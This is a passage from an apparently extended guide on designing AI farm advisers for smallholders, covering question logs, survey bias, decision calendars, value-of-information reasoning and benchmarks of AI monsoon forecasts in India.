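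Vota advises funders to count the buyers a farmer can sell to before and after a project, and to treat the project as ordinary extension if the number stays the same. This is a good test for an app that gives prices, but not for every adviser. Having a single buyer limits what a farmer earns per tonne, but she can still grow more tonnes. The Kenyan sugarcane growers who got text reminders had only one buyer, and their yields still rose.

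### When information loosens the constraint

Information can sometimes remove other obstacles. The simplest case is advice that saves money. According to Assefa and colleagues, farmers in Bangladesh who got a chart for judging rice plants by leaf colour and some basic rules used 8% less urea without losing any yield. They didn't need a voucher because following the advice left them with more cash than before.

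Information about bad products should work the same way. The cotton farmers in Gujarat were spending money on pesticides that no longer worked against their main pests. It costs a farmer nothing to stop buying a product she learns is ineffective, and she could spend the savings on something better. A record of past harvests might also help a farmer get a loan, if there is a lender nearby who would look at it.

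Uncertainty about whether an investment will pay is also partly a lack of information. Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Digital extension, price risk, and farm performance* with 792 maize-growing households in northern Nigeria. Extension agents used an app to work out how much fertiliser each farmer's plot needed and what return to expect from it. One group got this advice based on the current maize price. Another also learned how much the price tends to vary after harvest, from low, middle and high prices over the past nine years and the expected return at each. The control group got the standard regional recommendation.

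After two years, farmers who saw the range of prices were using about 15 kg more nutrients per hectare than the control group, an increase of 15%. Those who saw only one price were using about 3 kg more, which is indistinguishable from zero. From about 2.1 tonnes per hectare, maize yields rose by 0.37 tonnes for farmers who saw the range and 0.19 tonnes for those who saw one price. Income after costs rose by 14%, or about $69 per hectare, for farmers who saw the range.

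Nobody gave these farmers any money, so information alone got some of them to invest. It isn't clear why the range helped. It may have reassured farmers that even a bad price wouldn't ruin them, or it may have made the agent sound more honest.

However, only households in the richer half of the sample increased their fertiliser use. Farmers were also quicker to adopt practices that mainly required more labour, such as placing fertiliser next to each plant, than to buy more fertiliser. Oyinbo and colleagues point out that this could mean cash was scarcer than labour, or that farmers were trying the least risky parts of the advice first. Uncertainty was an obstacle for the richer half, and the app reduced it, but the poorer half probably faced a different obstacle.

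Soil advice alone also raised both fertiliser use and yields in a trial in Ethiopia cited by Assefa and colleagues. Vota cites a 2025 analysis by Robert Beach and colleagues, which found that digital information raised farmers' incomes by 6% on average (95% confidence interval 2% to 9%), although half of the ten studies detected no change. So an adviser that costs almost nothing to run can be worth building even when missing information isn't the main obstacle.

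### Deciding what to build

A developer can build the adviser, provide the other kind of help (credit, inputs or access to buyers), do both, or do neither. To choose, the developer can estimate how much each option would raise the value of the average user's output, subtract the cost of providing the help, and pick the option with the largest net gain.

The figures in the next table are made up. They assume that the adviser costs $1 per user and the other help costs $10.

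| Gain from advice alone | Gain from other help alone | Gain from both | Net gains, in the same order | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $4 | $8 | $3, −$6, −$3 | Build the adviser |
| $0 | $6 | $25 | −$1, −$4, $14 | Join the adviser to the other help |
| $0 | $15 | $15.50 | −$1, $5, $4.50 | Provide the other help without an adviser |
| $0 | $6 | $7 | −$1, −$4, −$4 | Build nothing |

Tanzania resembles the second row, since only the combination raised yields and it was still profitable after the full cost of the fertiliser and soil tests. Malawi is closer to the last row, because the extra maize was worth less than the voucher at local prices and the soil advice seems to have added almost nothing. Malawian farmers were still much better off financially, because the voucher replaced fertiliser they would have bought anyway, but a government can give farmers money without an AI adviser.

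In practice, estimates have wide margins of error, so a result of "no detectable effect" shouldn't automatically stop a project. A more sensible rule is to stop when even the benefit at the top of the confidence interval would not cover the cost. A one-cent text message will usually pass this test, while weekly visits from a trained neighbour may well fail it. Developers should also compare costs and benefits separately for different groups of users. The app in Nigeria might be worth offering by itself to the richer half of farmers but only with credit to the poorer half.

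Before looking for a partner, the developer should check whether different advice would avoid the constraint, such as crushing armyworm eggs by hand instead of spraying. If it wouldn't, the partner has to be someone who will still be there in five years. The gains in Tanzania disappeared when the vouchers ended. A lender who gets repaid, or a buyer who wants more maize, has a reason to continue that a research team doesn't.

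If no such partner exists, and even a perfect answer wouldn't change what users do, the developer shouldn't build the adviser. For example, a better model would not help a potato farmer who can sell only to the village middleman.

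## Learning which decisions users face

Once a developer has established that better information would help, they should find out which decisions people need it for. Existing services have recorded hundreds of thousands of farmers' questions, and these records are a good place to start. But they are skewed in ways that are easy to miss, so the developer should check them against interviews, time spent in the fields and a calendar of the season.

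### Logs of questions

Farmer.Chat, Digital Green's chatbot, takes questions by text, voice note or photo on WhatsApp and Telegram. A language model writes the answers from passages retrieved from a library of expert-vetted material. By October 2024, the chatbot had answered more than 300,000 questions in Kenya, India, Ethiopia and Nigeria and had over 15,000 users, according to *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues, 2024). The paper identifies yields, pest control and the weather as topics that users cared about.

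India has a much older record of farmers' questions. Since 2004, farmers have been able to call the government's Kisan Call Centres for free and ask an adviser questions in their own language. The government publishes each call's date, district, crop, question type and answer. These farmers also often ask about the weather and pests.

Logs like these are useful because they record questions people had a reason to ask, and nobody paid or prompted them to sit through an interview. The dates are also useful, since a sudden rise in questions about holes in maize leaves shows roughly when a pest reached a district.

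Knowing the topic of a question is often not enough to identify the decision behind it. A farmer who asks whether it will rain may be about to plant, spray, spread fertiliser or lay out a harvest to dry, and each of these needs a different forecast. The month and the crop help an analyst guess which it was, but the recorded question often doesn't, because call-centre staff tend to write down only that the farmer wanted information about the weather.

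Even a farmer's exact words can leave the decision unclear. Singh and colleagues give the example of a user who selects coffee and asks about the benefits of the Ruiru variety. That user may be choosing seedlings for a new plot or wondering whether to uproot trees that could still produce for many years. The chatbot's reply covers yield and disease resistance, which is most of what someone planting a new plot needs. Someone considering replacing their trees also needs to know how many harvests they would lose while the new ones grew.

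It also matters who is asking. Farmer.Chat's 8,805 users in Kenya include government extension agents and "lead farmers", who each pass on advice to 15 to 30 others. A lead farmer's question might be about their own field or represent a whole village. Some people also ask far more questions than others, as on Avaaj Otalo, so a developer should count the households that raised a subject as well as the number of questions.

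### Three ways a log misleads

To ask a question, a farmer needs a phone with credit, some confidence with the app and a few free minutes, so the farmers who ask are not a random sample.

People also ask what they think the system can answer. Farmer.Chat has new users choose a category and a crop before they ask anything, then suggests related topics and follow-up questions. These prompts make it easier to use, but they also mean that some logged questions began as the designers' ideas. Developers can reduce this problem by marking which questions users came up with unprompted. The questions the system failed to answer are also worth examining. Farmer.Chat successfully answers more than 75% of questions, so up to a quarter may fall outside what its builders prepared for. Users who get a poor answer on a subject will probably stop raising it.

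Finally, nobody asks about a problem they haven't noticed.

An invented example shows how far these biases can distort a log. Suppose that 300 farmers face each of three decisions. The number of questions in the log is then

questions = farmers who face the decision × share who notice it × share of those who think the app can help × share of those who get round to asking

| Decision | Farmers | Notice it | Think the app can help | Get round to asking | Questions |
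|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to treat caterpillars | 300 | 90% | 80% | 25% | 54 |
| When to sell stored maize | 300 | 90% | 20% | 25% | about 14 |
| How many plants to leave in each hole | 300 | 5% | 80% | 25% | 3 |

Someone who read only the last column would conclude that caterpillars matter eighteen times as much as crowded plants. A developer who knew the other percentages could divide them out and get back to 300. A survey can supply rough figures for who has a phone and what people expect of the app. But if nobody has noticed a problem, the log contains no questions about it, and no correction can recover the number of people who have it.

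The bias can also reinforce itself. Digital Green's benchmark starts from the question types that make up most of the traffic. This is a sensible way to serve existing users, but a team that improves only its answers to common questions will attract more of the people who ask them.

### Who drops out of the record

In rural Ethiopia, married men are about five times as likely as their wives to own a phone, according to research that Yesigat, Abate and Spielman cite. If every owner asked the same number of questions, wives would ask only one in six of these couples' questions, even if husbands and wives had the same needs. Their needs often differ, because men and women may do different jobs on the farm.

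The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) surveyed more than 1,500 households in Kenya's two main potato-growing counties and found a gap between owning a phone and using it for farming. When a woman was the sole owner of a phone, it was more often a basic model, which can't be used for services that need WhatsApp.

*Error 404 farmer not found* (2025) describes fieldwork in Kenya and Zambia by Susan Wyche and colleagues, which drew attention to how families share phones and how hard it is to write a message on a small screen with a worn-out, twelve-key keypad. If a wife asks a question from her husband's phone, a log that identifies people by phone number will record the question as his. People who read little, or whose "5" key no longer works, may never send a message.

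Women don't always use digital services less than men, however. 60 Decibels reports on a survey of 1,374 Nigerian farmers in the 2023–24 season, carried out by the country's statistics bureau and the World Bank. About two in five had used a digital farming service at least once, with no significant difference between men and women. A developer should therefore measure the gap where the adviser will run instead of assuming one. Women may also use a service as much as men and still not get what they need. A Nigerian study described in The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigeria advances agricultural transformation through digital innovation* concluded that digital services had not adequately met the particular needs of women farmers.

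Voice services reach some of the people who would otherwise be missing. Crop2Cash, a Nigerian company, runs an AI hotline in Yoruba, Hausa and English. It has served over 12,000 farmers, and the average call lasts 18 minutes, according to GSMA's *Cultivating Climate Resilience for Farmers through Digital Technology* (2025). GSMA, the mobile phone industry's trade body, helped fund the company's work. A call that long gives farmers time to explain what has already gone wrong, what the shop has in stock and who else has an opinion, which would be hard to fit into a text message. But they may also spend some of that time repeating what the software misheard, so the length of a call doesn't show whether it went well.

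A service can also call farmers first. The non-profit PxD has been sending voice messages in Hausa to farmers in northern Nigeria since 2025, and requires at least 40% of the people on its lists to be women. Farmers answer about 72% of the calls, by PxD's own count in *Digital Precision Agricultural Extension (DPAE) platform Nigeria*. Calling first can reach farmers who wouldn't think to ring in, although someone else may answer when the service calls a woman on the list.

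Local radio reaches people who use no digital service at all. In a survey of Nigerian rice farmers that Bamishaye and Frewer summarise, radio was the most common device. IFPRI's *Listening at scale* (2026) presents local radio as a guide to what farmers are worried about, and AI speech technology as a way to bring more women into farm advice. In the 2010s, a United Nations lab in Kampala had already built software that transcribed Ugandan talk shows in Luganda and Acholi so that analysts could search for what people were discussing.

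Radio is biased too. The producer picks the subject, and callers are people who have a phone and don't mind the whole district hearing them. A farmer is unlikely to admit on air that she owes money to the local trader. Speech recognition is also weaker in languages with little recorded speech. But these biases differ from a chatbot's, so if a complaint is common on the radio and absent from the chatbot's log, the chatbot has probably missed it.

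### Surveys and interviews

A survey can reach people who never ask the system anything, but the answers depend heavily on how the researchers word the question.

Two studies suggest different answers to whether Nigerian farmers want weather information. In the one that The Guardian Nigeria describes, only a small proportion of small-scale farmers showed an interest in weather forecasts. But an early version of *Try before you buy* reports that farmers would pay more for climate advice than for any other kind.

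The two studies questioned different people, and advice about the climate may include more than a forecast. They also used different methods. *Try before you buy* used a choice experiment, in which people choose between packages of advice with different contents and prices. Nobody has to say what a forecast is worth. Researchers work it out from the choices, usually by assuming that a person's satisfaction with a package is a weighted sum of its features and its price:

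satisfaction = *b* × (includes the forecast) − *c* × (price in dollars)

The most the person would pay for the forecast is *b*/*c*, the price at which the two terms cancel. If the choices imply that *b* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.6, the forecast is worth $1.50 to that person. This method forces people to give something up, whereas in an ordinary survey they can express an interest in everything. But in these experiments people don't usually have to pay the prices they choose, so the amounts are often too high.

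What people want also depends on what they have tried. *Try Before You Buy* (Oyinbo, Chamberlin and Maertens, 2026) compares farmers who had received two years of free tailored advice with a control group. The control group would pay about $1 to $2 a year for the different kinds of advice. Farmers who had tried it would pay 19% to 85% more, though still not enough to cover the cost of providing it. The increases were notable for advice on soil fertility and market information, and a developer who had surveyed only the control group would have underestimated how much farmers would come to value these subjects.

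Surveys about phones have the same problem. Farmers in the study that The Guardian Nigeria describes overwhelmingly preferred smartphones for receiving advice. Bamishaye and Frewer report that few rice farmers owned one, and that 80% preferred to get information by audio and 50% by text. Both results can be true, since people may well prefer a phone they can't afford. A developer who builds for the preferred device will learn mostly about the decisions of better-off farmers.

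Questions about a specific event produce better evidence than questions about needs in general. The psychologist John Flanagan developed this approach with American airmen in the Second World War by collecting accounts of particular incidents instead of opinions about what makes a good pilot. An interviewer could start by asking a farmer about the last bag of fertiliser the household bought or decided not to buy, then ask what else they could have done with the money, what they knew at the time, and who made the final decision. Husbands and wives may disagree about who decided, so it helps to ask them separately.

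People forget, and they later make their reasons sound neater than they were. Avaaj Otalo chose its messages by polling farmers every week, which gave them less time to forget than an end-of-season survey would have.

### Growing more or selling better

Most farm advisers focus on growing crops. IFPRI's research on a private advisory platform in northern Nigeria suggests that this focus can miss what users value most. The research combined figures with people's own accounts, and the title of the working paper, *Selling better rather than growing more*, states the main finding. IFPRI's article for general readers, *Selling more rather than growing more* (2026), presents the result as a challenge to assumptions about how people use advisory apps.

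The change from "better" to "more" would matter to a designer. A farmer who wants to sell better may be looking for a higher price or a buyer who pays on time, and has to choose where and when to sell, while one who wants to sell more may need help finding any buyer for the surplus.

This evidence covers only one company's users, and the company's other services may have attracted people who wanted to sell. The platform is probably Crop2Cash, the Nigerian case in IFPRI's *Private sector led digital agricultural extension for smallholder farmers*. Crop2Cash runs a marketplace alongside its advice. Its agents also help farmers use its services on basic phones, so some recorded requests may reflect an agent's suggestions.

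The finding fits with the rise in how much Nigerian farmers would pay for market information after two years of free advice. But a farmer can value help with selling and still gain nothing from a text message with today's price, as happened to the potato growers in West Bengal, who had nobody else to sell to.

Wyche and Charles Steinfield studied mFarm, a Kenyan service that texted market prices to farmers. According to ICTworks' summary of the study, many farmers didn't use it, partly because they thought of their phones as a way to talk to friends and family. Anyone who had only mFarm's records might have wrongly concluded that Kenyan farmers weren't interested in prices.

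### What farmers don't notice

Watching people work can uncover things they wouldn't think to mention. Wyche's fieldwork revealed the worn-out keypads, which a farmer would be unlikely to bring up in a survey about maize. Observers can also notice when nobody is doing a job, or check whether a field matches its owner's description.

But observing farmers takes a lot of time, so observers usually see few people, often for only part of one season. People also behave differently when a visitor is watching. An observer has to know what to look for, and may overlook the same things the farmers do.

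The best evidence on unnoticed decisions comes from *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014), a study of seaweed farmers on Nusa Penida, an Indonesian island near Bali. The farmers tie small pieces of seaweed, called pods, to lines in shallow water. They harvest after five or six weeks, keep some of the crop to replant, and sell the rest. They can therefore compare several harvests a year, which should make it easy to learn what works.

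In a survey of 489 farmers, most didn't treat pod size as a decision, though they chose a size every time they planted. Nearly all could say how far apart they placed their pods and how long they left them to grow. But more than four-fifths didn't know how big their pods were, and about as many wouldn't guess what the best size might be.

The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 of the farmers, varying the size of the pods and in some cases the spacing. Pod size made a considerable difference to income, and many farmers were using sizes far from the best one. The farmers already had access to this evidence, because they had helped with the trials and seen the seaweed grow, but they began to change their pod sizes only after the researchers gave them a summary of which sizes had earned the most on their plots.

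Hanna and colleagues explain this with a model in which paying attention has a cost. In a simplified version, a farmer tracks something only if

chance that it matters × gain from getting it right > cost of keeping track

A farmer who is almost sure that pod size doesn't matter won't track it, and so never sees the evidence that it matters. The farmer can stay wrong through years of harvests and has no reason to ask anyone for help.

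The trials covered one crop on one island, and farmers may have acted on the summary partly because visiting researchers took the trouble to explain it. Developers can still try a similar approach by listing everything that affects the harvest, asking farmers for the current value of each item, and noting which values they don't know. A farmer who can't say how many maize plants are growing in a square metre may, like the seaweed growers, be overlooking something that affects the harvest. Small comparisons on farmers' own plots would then show whether the neglected item matters there, and an adviser could present the results.

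### A calendar of the season

A developer can also map users' decisions on a calendar, starting with the crop rather than the user. The developer goes through the last season week by week with a few farmers and an agronomist, asking what the farmer could have done differently at each point. Together they mark when money came in and when it ran out, since a decision about fertiliser matters little in a month when nobody can buy any.

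This fills gaps in the logs from times of year when fewer people use the service. In the Nigerian survey that 60 Decibels reports, 29% of farmers used digital information services at planting time, but fewer than 10% did later in the season. The drop may simply reflect what the services offered. Farmers still have to decide how to store the crop and when to sell it, but a log with hardly any questions about either would make these decisions look unimportant.

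A calendar also helps to establish how early advice has to arrive:

last useful day for advice = last day the practice works − days needed to find the money − days needed to fetch the supplies

Suppose a second dose of fertiliser is worth applying up to 42 days after planting. If a household needs ten days to raise the money and three to get the bag home, advice that arrives after day 29 is too late. A calendar that lists only farm work would put the decision almost two weeks too late.

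Official calendars can be misleading because they are often written as if the rains come on time and every household has enough labour. They also tend to leave out alternatives to the recommended jobs. The farmers in the room can correct most of this, but the agronomist should be there too, to add choices that none of the farmers has noticed.

### From a month of questions to a table of decisions

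The following example is invented. A cooperative in western Kenya runs a chatbot, and most of its members planted maize on 1 April. During April, they ask 400 questions about maize:

| Question | Number |
|---|---|
| What is eating my maize? | 120 |
| When will it rain? | 90 |
| Which fertiliser is best? | 75 |
| Why are the leaves yellow? | 60 |
| What is maize selling for? | 35 |
| Which seed is best? | 20 |

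The developer phones one in five of the people who asked questions and finds out what they meant to do with the answer. Of the 18 who asked about rain, ten were deciding whether to replant gaps where seed had failed, and eight were deciding when to spread fertiliser. Of the 12 who asked about yellow leaves, nine were thinking of buying fertiliser, and three had waterlogged patches and were considering a drain.

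Scaled up to the whole month, that makes 75 + 45 + 40 = 160 questions about the second dose of fertiliser, which now overtakes caterpillars, at 120. The developer also finds that two extension agents sent 70 of the caterpillar questions while preparing a training session, so only 50 came from farmers and the gap is wider still.

The 20 questions about seed arrived too late for this season, so the developer counts seed as a decision for the next one. The developer also adds two decisions that nobody asked about. An agronomist visiting the fields sees three or four plants crowded into many of the holes. Several women say in interviews that the hardest choice in April is whether to pay someone to help with the weeding.

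| Decision | Decide by | Options | Facts that decide it | Who decides | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replant gaps | 20 April | Replant maize, fill in with beans, leave the gaps | Number of empty holes, rain expected that week, seed left over | Wife | Questions about rain |
| Pay for help with weeding | 22 April | Hire someone, use family labour, weed half the plot first | Daily wage, who is free, how thick the weeds are | Wife asks, husband pays | Interviews with women |
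| Thin the plants | 25 April | Leave one plant per hole, leave two, leave them all | Distance between holes, soil fertility, usual rainfall | Wife | Field visit |
| Treat caterpillars | Every week from mid-April | Pick them off, use ash or soil, spray, do nothing | Share of plants with fresh damage, age of the plants, spare hours, cash | Wife, unless they need to buy a spray | Questions about pests |
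| Apply more fertiliser | 30 April | Buy a full bag, buy half for the best part of the plot, use manure, do nothing | Cash, price of a bag, colour of the leaves, likely maize price | Husband | Questions about fertiliser, yellow leaves and rain |
| Dig a drain | Before the next heavy rain | Dig, plant something else there, leave it | How long the water stands, spare labour | Husband | Questions about yellow leaves |
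| Sell last season's maize | Each market day | Sell it all, sell some, keep it | Offers from buyers within reach, food needed until harvest, insect damage, school fees | Both | Questions about prices |
| Choose next season's seed | Before the next planting | Saved seed, the same hybrid, a different hybrid | This year's harvest, price of seed, how long the rains usually last | Husband | Questions about seed |

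The deadline for fertiliser is 30 April even though the dose would still work on 13 May, because these households need 13 days to find the money and fetch the bag.

The husbands in this example own most of the phones, but their wives make two of the eight decisions alone and have a say in three more. If the cooperative sends advice about thinning to the husband's phone, the advice may never reach the person who does the thinning. The fourth column also lists what the chatbot would have to find out to give useful advice. Hardly any of the 400 questions mentioned cash, and none mentioned school fees.

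Before anyone builds from the table, the developer should read it to a dozen farmers who had no part in making it. They may say that no one in the area sells half-bags of fertiliser, in which case that option should be removed. The developer should also repeat the exercise in other months, since April's questions contain almost nothing about drying and storing the next harvest.

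## Choosing the decision that better information would change

The invented cooperative in western Kenya has a table of eight decisions, and a developer can't build good advice for all of them at once. It's best to start with the decision that better information would most improve. That may not be the one farmers ask about most, or the one with the most money at stake, because a farmer who would make the same choice anyway gains nothing from knowing more.

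### What information is worth

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, set out how to calculate this in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Howard argued that probabilities alone can't tell you what a piece of information is worth, because its worth also depends on the consequences of acting on it. The value of information is the difference between two averages:

value of information = E[ max E(payoff | signal) ] − max E(payoff)

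E is a probability-weighted average, and max means the farmer picks the best available action. In the first term, the farmer chooses after seeing the signal, such as a forecast, and in the second without it.

Suppose it has rained for a few days and a farmer has to decide whether to plant. If the rainy season has truly started, early planting pays off. If this is a false start, a dry spell will kill most of the seedlings. These payoffs are made up:

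| | Rains have truly started (chance 0.6) | False start (chance 0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant now | 100 | 20 | 68 |
| Wait | 70 | 60 | 66 |

Without a forecast, the farmer's best choice is to plant, which yields an average of 68. A farmer who knew whether the start was true or false would plant after a true start and wait after a false one, for an average of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 16, and no forecast can be worth more than that.

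A forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the rains have started, predicts a true start 56% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). When it does, the chance of a true start rises to 0.48/0.56, or 86%, and the farmer plants. The other 44% of the time, the chance falls to 27% and the farmer waits. The average payoff is 77.2, so the forecast is worth 9.2.

We can get the same answer more quickly. The forecast changes the farmer's choice only when it predicts a false start, which has a probability of 0.44. In those cases waiting pays 62.7 on average and planting would have paid 41.8, a gain of 20.9. The forecast is worth 0.44 × 20.9 = 9.2. So the value of information is the chance that it changes the choice, multiplied by the average gain when it does.

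A less accurate forecast is worth less. If it is right with probability *q*, a farmer who follows it averages 50 + 34*q*, which beats 68 only if *q* is above about 53%. Below that, the farmer does better to ignore it, and it is worth nothing. (A forecast that was wrong more than 53% of the time would be useful again to anyone who knew to do the opposite.)

The same forecast can be worth nothing to another farmer. A farmer who was already 90% sure that the rains had started would still be 69% sure after the forecast predicted a false start. Planting is the better choice whenever the chance that the rains have started is above 57%, so this farmer plants either way. A farmer who must plant this week, perhaps because the hired tractor is leaving, gets no value from even a perfect forecast.

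A developer can use the quick version to rank a table of decisions. The question about what farmers would do differently tomorrow gives a rough figure for how often an answer would change the choice, and small comparisons on farmers' plots give the gain. Here are some invented figures for four of the cooperative's decisions, each of which 300 households face:

| Decision | Chance the answer changes the choice | Average gain when it does | Total for 300 households |
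|---|---|---|---|
| Thin the plants | 50% | $6 | $900 |
| Apply more fertiliser | 30% | $8 | $720 |
| Choose next season's seed | 5% | $30 | $450 |
| Treat caterpillars | 10% | $4 | $120 |

Thinning ranks first, although nobody asked about it. Most of the logged questions were about caterpillars, which rank last. Changing a household's choice of seed would bring the largest gain, but most households would buy the same seed even with better information. The figures will be rough in practice, but they only need to be accurate enough to distinguish $900 from $120.

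### Good news and bad news in Telangana

Each year, weeks before the summer monsoon brings most of their rain, Indian farmers have to decide how much land to prepare, what to grow and whether to look for other work. A late monsoon shortens the growing season. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) estimate that a three-week delay lowers rice yields by 2% to 3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2% to 8.6%, even if the same amount of rain falls.

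In 2022, researchers ran a randomised trial in 250 villages in Telangana, India, to test whether a monsoon forecast would help farmers. Farmers in 100 villages could get a forecast, about 40 days ahead, of when the monsoon would start. Farmers in 50 villages could get insurance against a late monsoon, and those in the other 100 got neither. The forecast came from a statistical method developed at a climate institute in Potsdam, so the trial doesn't test the AI forecasts that came later. The researchers told farmers that the method's forecasts had been within a week of the actual start in 37 of the past 50 years.

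Before researchers shared the forecast, each farmer spread ten beans over a calendar divided into roughly two-week periods, putting more beans on the periods when the monsoon seemed more likely to start. Some farmers expected it up to four weeks earlier than others. The forecast that year was for an average start, which was bad news for farmers who had expected an early monsoon, good news for those who had expected a late one, and what the rest already expected.

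| What farmers had expected | Change in land cultivated | Change in spending on inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An early start (bad news) | −22% | −9%, indistinguishable from zero |
| An average start (no news) | −3%, indistinguishable from zero | −4%, indistinguishable from zero |
| A late start (good news) | +21%, just short of the usual threshold | +31% |

The farmers who got good news were also 17 percentage points more likely to plant a cash crop. Averaged across all the farmers, the forecast had almost no effect on investment, because the increases and the cuts cancelled out. Without the beans, the researchers might have concluded that farmers had ignored the forecast.

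The 22% cut is one of the firmer results. It holds up after Burlig and colleagues correct for the number of outcomes they tested. NBER's *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India* (2024), which summarizes an earlier version of the paper, also reports a 22% cut, whereas the increase after good news has since gone from 15% to 21%. The rest of the response to bad news is less clear. An index that combines land, cash crops and spending fell by only 0.08 standard deviations, which could be chance. The researchers had planned to split farmers into two groups, but used three because about 40% of farmers expected a start date within the forecast's range. Other ways of dividing the farmers give similar results.

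It is harder to tell whether the forecast left farmers better off. Heavy floods hit many of the villages in July, and farmers who had invested more had more to lose. Farmers who got good news did not earn detectably more from farming. Those who got bad news earned about $400 less, but that estimate is not statistically significant either. Among the 46% of farmers who reported no flood losses, good news raised the harvest by 57%, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Across all the farmers with forecasts, spending on food rose by 7% and an index of welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations, which is just statistically significant (p = 0.048).

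### A benchmark for planting

Extending such a forecast to the rest of India required finding models that could predict the right thing. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI weather models and one conventional model based on atmospheric physics. The AI models learn from decades of weather records to predict the next few hours, then build longer forecasts by repeating that step. Many are free to use, and they need far less computing power than a conventional model.

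Weather researchers usually score models on quantities such as the pressure pattern several kilometres up. Those scores have the same weakness as question-and-answer benchmarks for chatbots, since a model can score well without helping a farmer decide whether to plant. Masiwal and colleagues started with the planting decision and worked back to what a model had to predict to inform it.

They first needed a definition of the start of the monsoon that would matter to a farmer deciding when to plant. The best-known date, the monsoon's arrival in Kerala at the southern tip of India, correlates only weakly with when the rains start elsewhere, so they began with an existing definition from agronomy. Under that definition, the season starts at a given place on the first wet day of a five-day spell that brings at least as much rain as a typical wet spell there, provided no ten-day dry spell follows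 within 30 days.

That last condition protects the seedlings, but it is very hard to forecast. To predict a start 15 days ahead, a model would have to get the rainfall roughly right for 45 days. So they replaced it with a simpler condition, that the wet spell must come after 2 June, the median date on which the monsoon reaches Kerala. This removes about 74% of false starts but misses any season that truly begins in May.

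Many tests of weather models start each forecast a few days before an event that the researchers know took place. A model can't raise a false alarm in a test like that. Masiwal and colleagues ran forecasts twice a week from early May, as a real service would, and counted two kinds of error separately:

false alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct forecasts of no start)

miss rate = missed starts / all starts in the forecast period

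A forecast of rain tomorrow counts as a false alarm if the season starts two weeks later. The predicted date has to be within three days of the true date in forecasts for the next 15 days, and within five days in forecasts for days 16 to 30. False alarms and missed starts cost farmers different amounts. A farmer who trusts a false alarm may lose the seed, while one who trusts a forecast that misses the start may plant late and lose part of the season. In the made-up table of payoffs, planting into a false start costs 40 compared with waiting, and waiting through a true start costs 30. The gap between the two losses is probably much wider for a family with no savings.

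For forecasts up to 15 days ahead, most of the models were closer to the true date than the historical average was, by about two days in central India. Beyond 15 days, most were no better than the average, though a few remained somewhat more accurate up to about three weeks ahead.

No model was best on every measure or in every region. One model's typical error was competitive, but in some years it failed to predict any monsoon start. Over 30 days, the conventional model had more accurate probabilities than Google's NeuralGCM but was worse at telling likely weeks from unlikely ones. Some of this variation is noise, because the monsoon starts only once a year and most of the AI models had been trained on all but the last six years of data, so few starts were left to test them on. The researchers added 1965 to 1978, which came before the training data for nearly all the models, but the weather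 observations needed to start a forecast were poorer then.

The team, led by the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, chose two models partly on practical grounds. They ruled out one because they couldn't run it in real time, another because it had too little skill beyond two weeks, a third because of its missed years, and a fourth because it took about a hundred times as much computing as the others. That left NeuralGCM and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' AIFS. The institute has since announced that these two "consistently outperformed" the other models, which is a stronger claim than the benchmark supports.

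### What the farmer already knows

The benchmark compared each model with a fixed baseline, the monsoon's average past start date. This baseline is easy to beat late in the season. By the end of June, most of its probability is still on dates that have passed, even though a farmer whose fields are dry knows the rains haven't come yet.

Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, replaced the calendar with a model of what a farmer could reasonably expect. It starts from the same historical dates, then drops the ones that have passed and scales up the rest. They give the example of an area around 18°N where the monsoon hasn't started by 26 June. The fixed calendar puts the chance that it will start in the following week at 9%, and the new baseline puts it at 42%. The two are linked by the rule for conditional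 probability:

chance next week, given no start so far = chance of a start in that week / chance of no start by 26 June

The published figures imply that the monsoon is still missing on 26 June in about 21% of years, since 0.09/0.21 is roughly 0.42.

The choice of baseline can change whether a model looks good or bad. Suppose the true chance of a start is 42% and an AI model estimates it at 30%. Researchers often grade probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where a start counts as 1 and no start as 0, so lower scores are better. For a forecast of *p*, the average score is 0.42(1 − *p*)² + 0.58*p*².

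| Forecast | Chance of a start next week | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | 9% | 0.353 |
| Invented AI model | 30% | 0.258 |
| What the farmer already knows | 42% | 0.244 |

The AI model beats the calendar by 27%, but a farmer who believed its forecast would be worse informed than before. A farmer who hires a plough team whenever the chance is above 40% would make the wrong choice by following the forecast.

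Aitken and colleagues found that the real AI models, used alone, failed this test at lead times beyond one week. Their rainfall forecasts become less accurate further ahead, whereas the historical record is about as useful four weeks ahead as one. The models are also overconfident. When NeuralGCM gives a high probability that the rains will start in a given period, they start then less often than it predicts. Correcting for the overconfidence helped, but at longer lead times the corrected model still did worse than the farmer's baseline on some measures. None of the models can forecast far enough ahead to rule out the dry spell after the first rain.

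The solution was to combine them in a statistical model. For each of the next four weeks, the model takes the farmer's baseline, along with the wettest five days and driest ten days that AIFS and NeuralGCM predict, and learns from past years how much weight to give each. It gives a predicted wet spell less weight at times of year when dry weather tends to follow. In tests on 2000 to 2024, the blend's Brier score one week ahead was about 15% better than the baseline's, and the advantage shrank in later weeks but lasted all four. In tests on 1965 to 1978, the advantage was smaller and lasted three weeks.

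These scores may be slightly too good. The AI models had trained on most of the years from 2000 to 2024, and the researchers picked the blend that did best. They found no sign, though, that the models did better in their training years.

### Six propositions about useful forecasts

Aitken and colleagues also prove six propositions about when a forecast helps people whose circumstances the forecaster doesn't know. In their model, each farmer chooses the action with the best expected payoff, and the payoff depends on the weather and on that farmer's land, money and alternatives. One farmer's choice doesn't affect another's payoff. Some farmers replace their own estimate with the forecast because they assume the forecaster has already accounted for everything they know.

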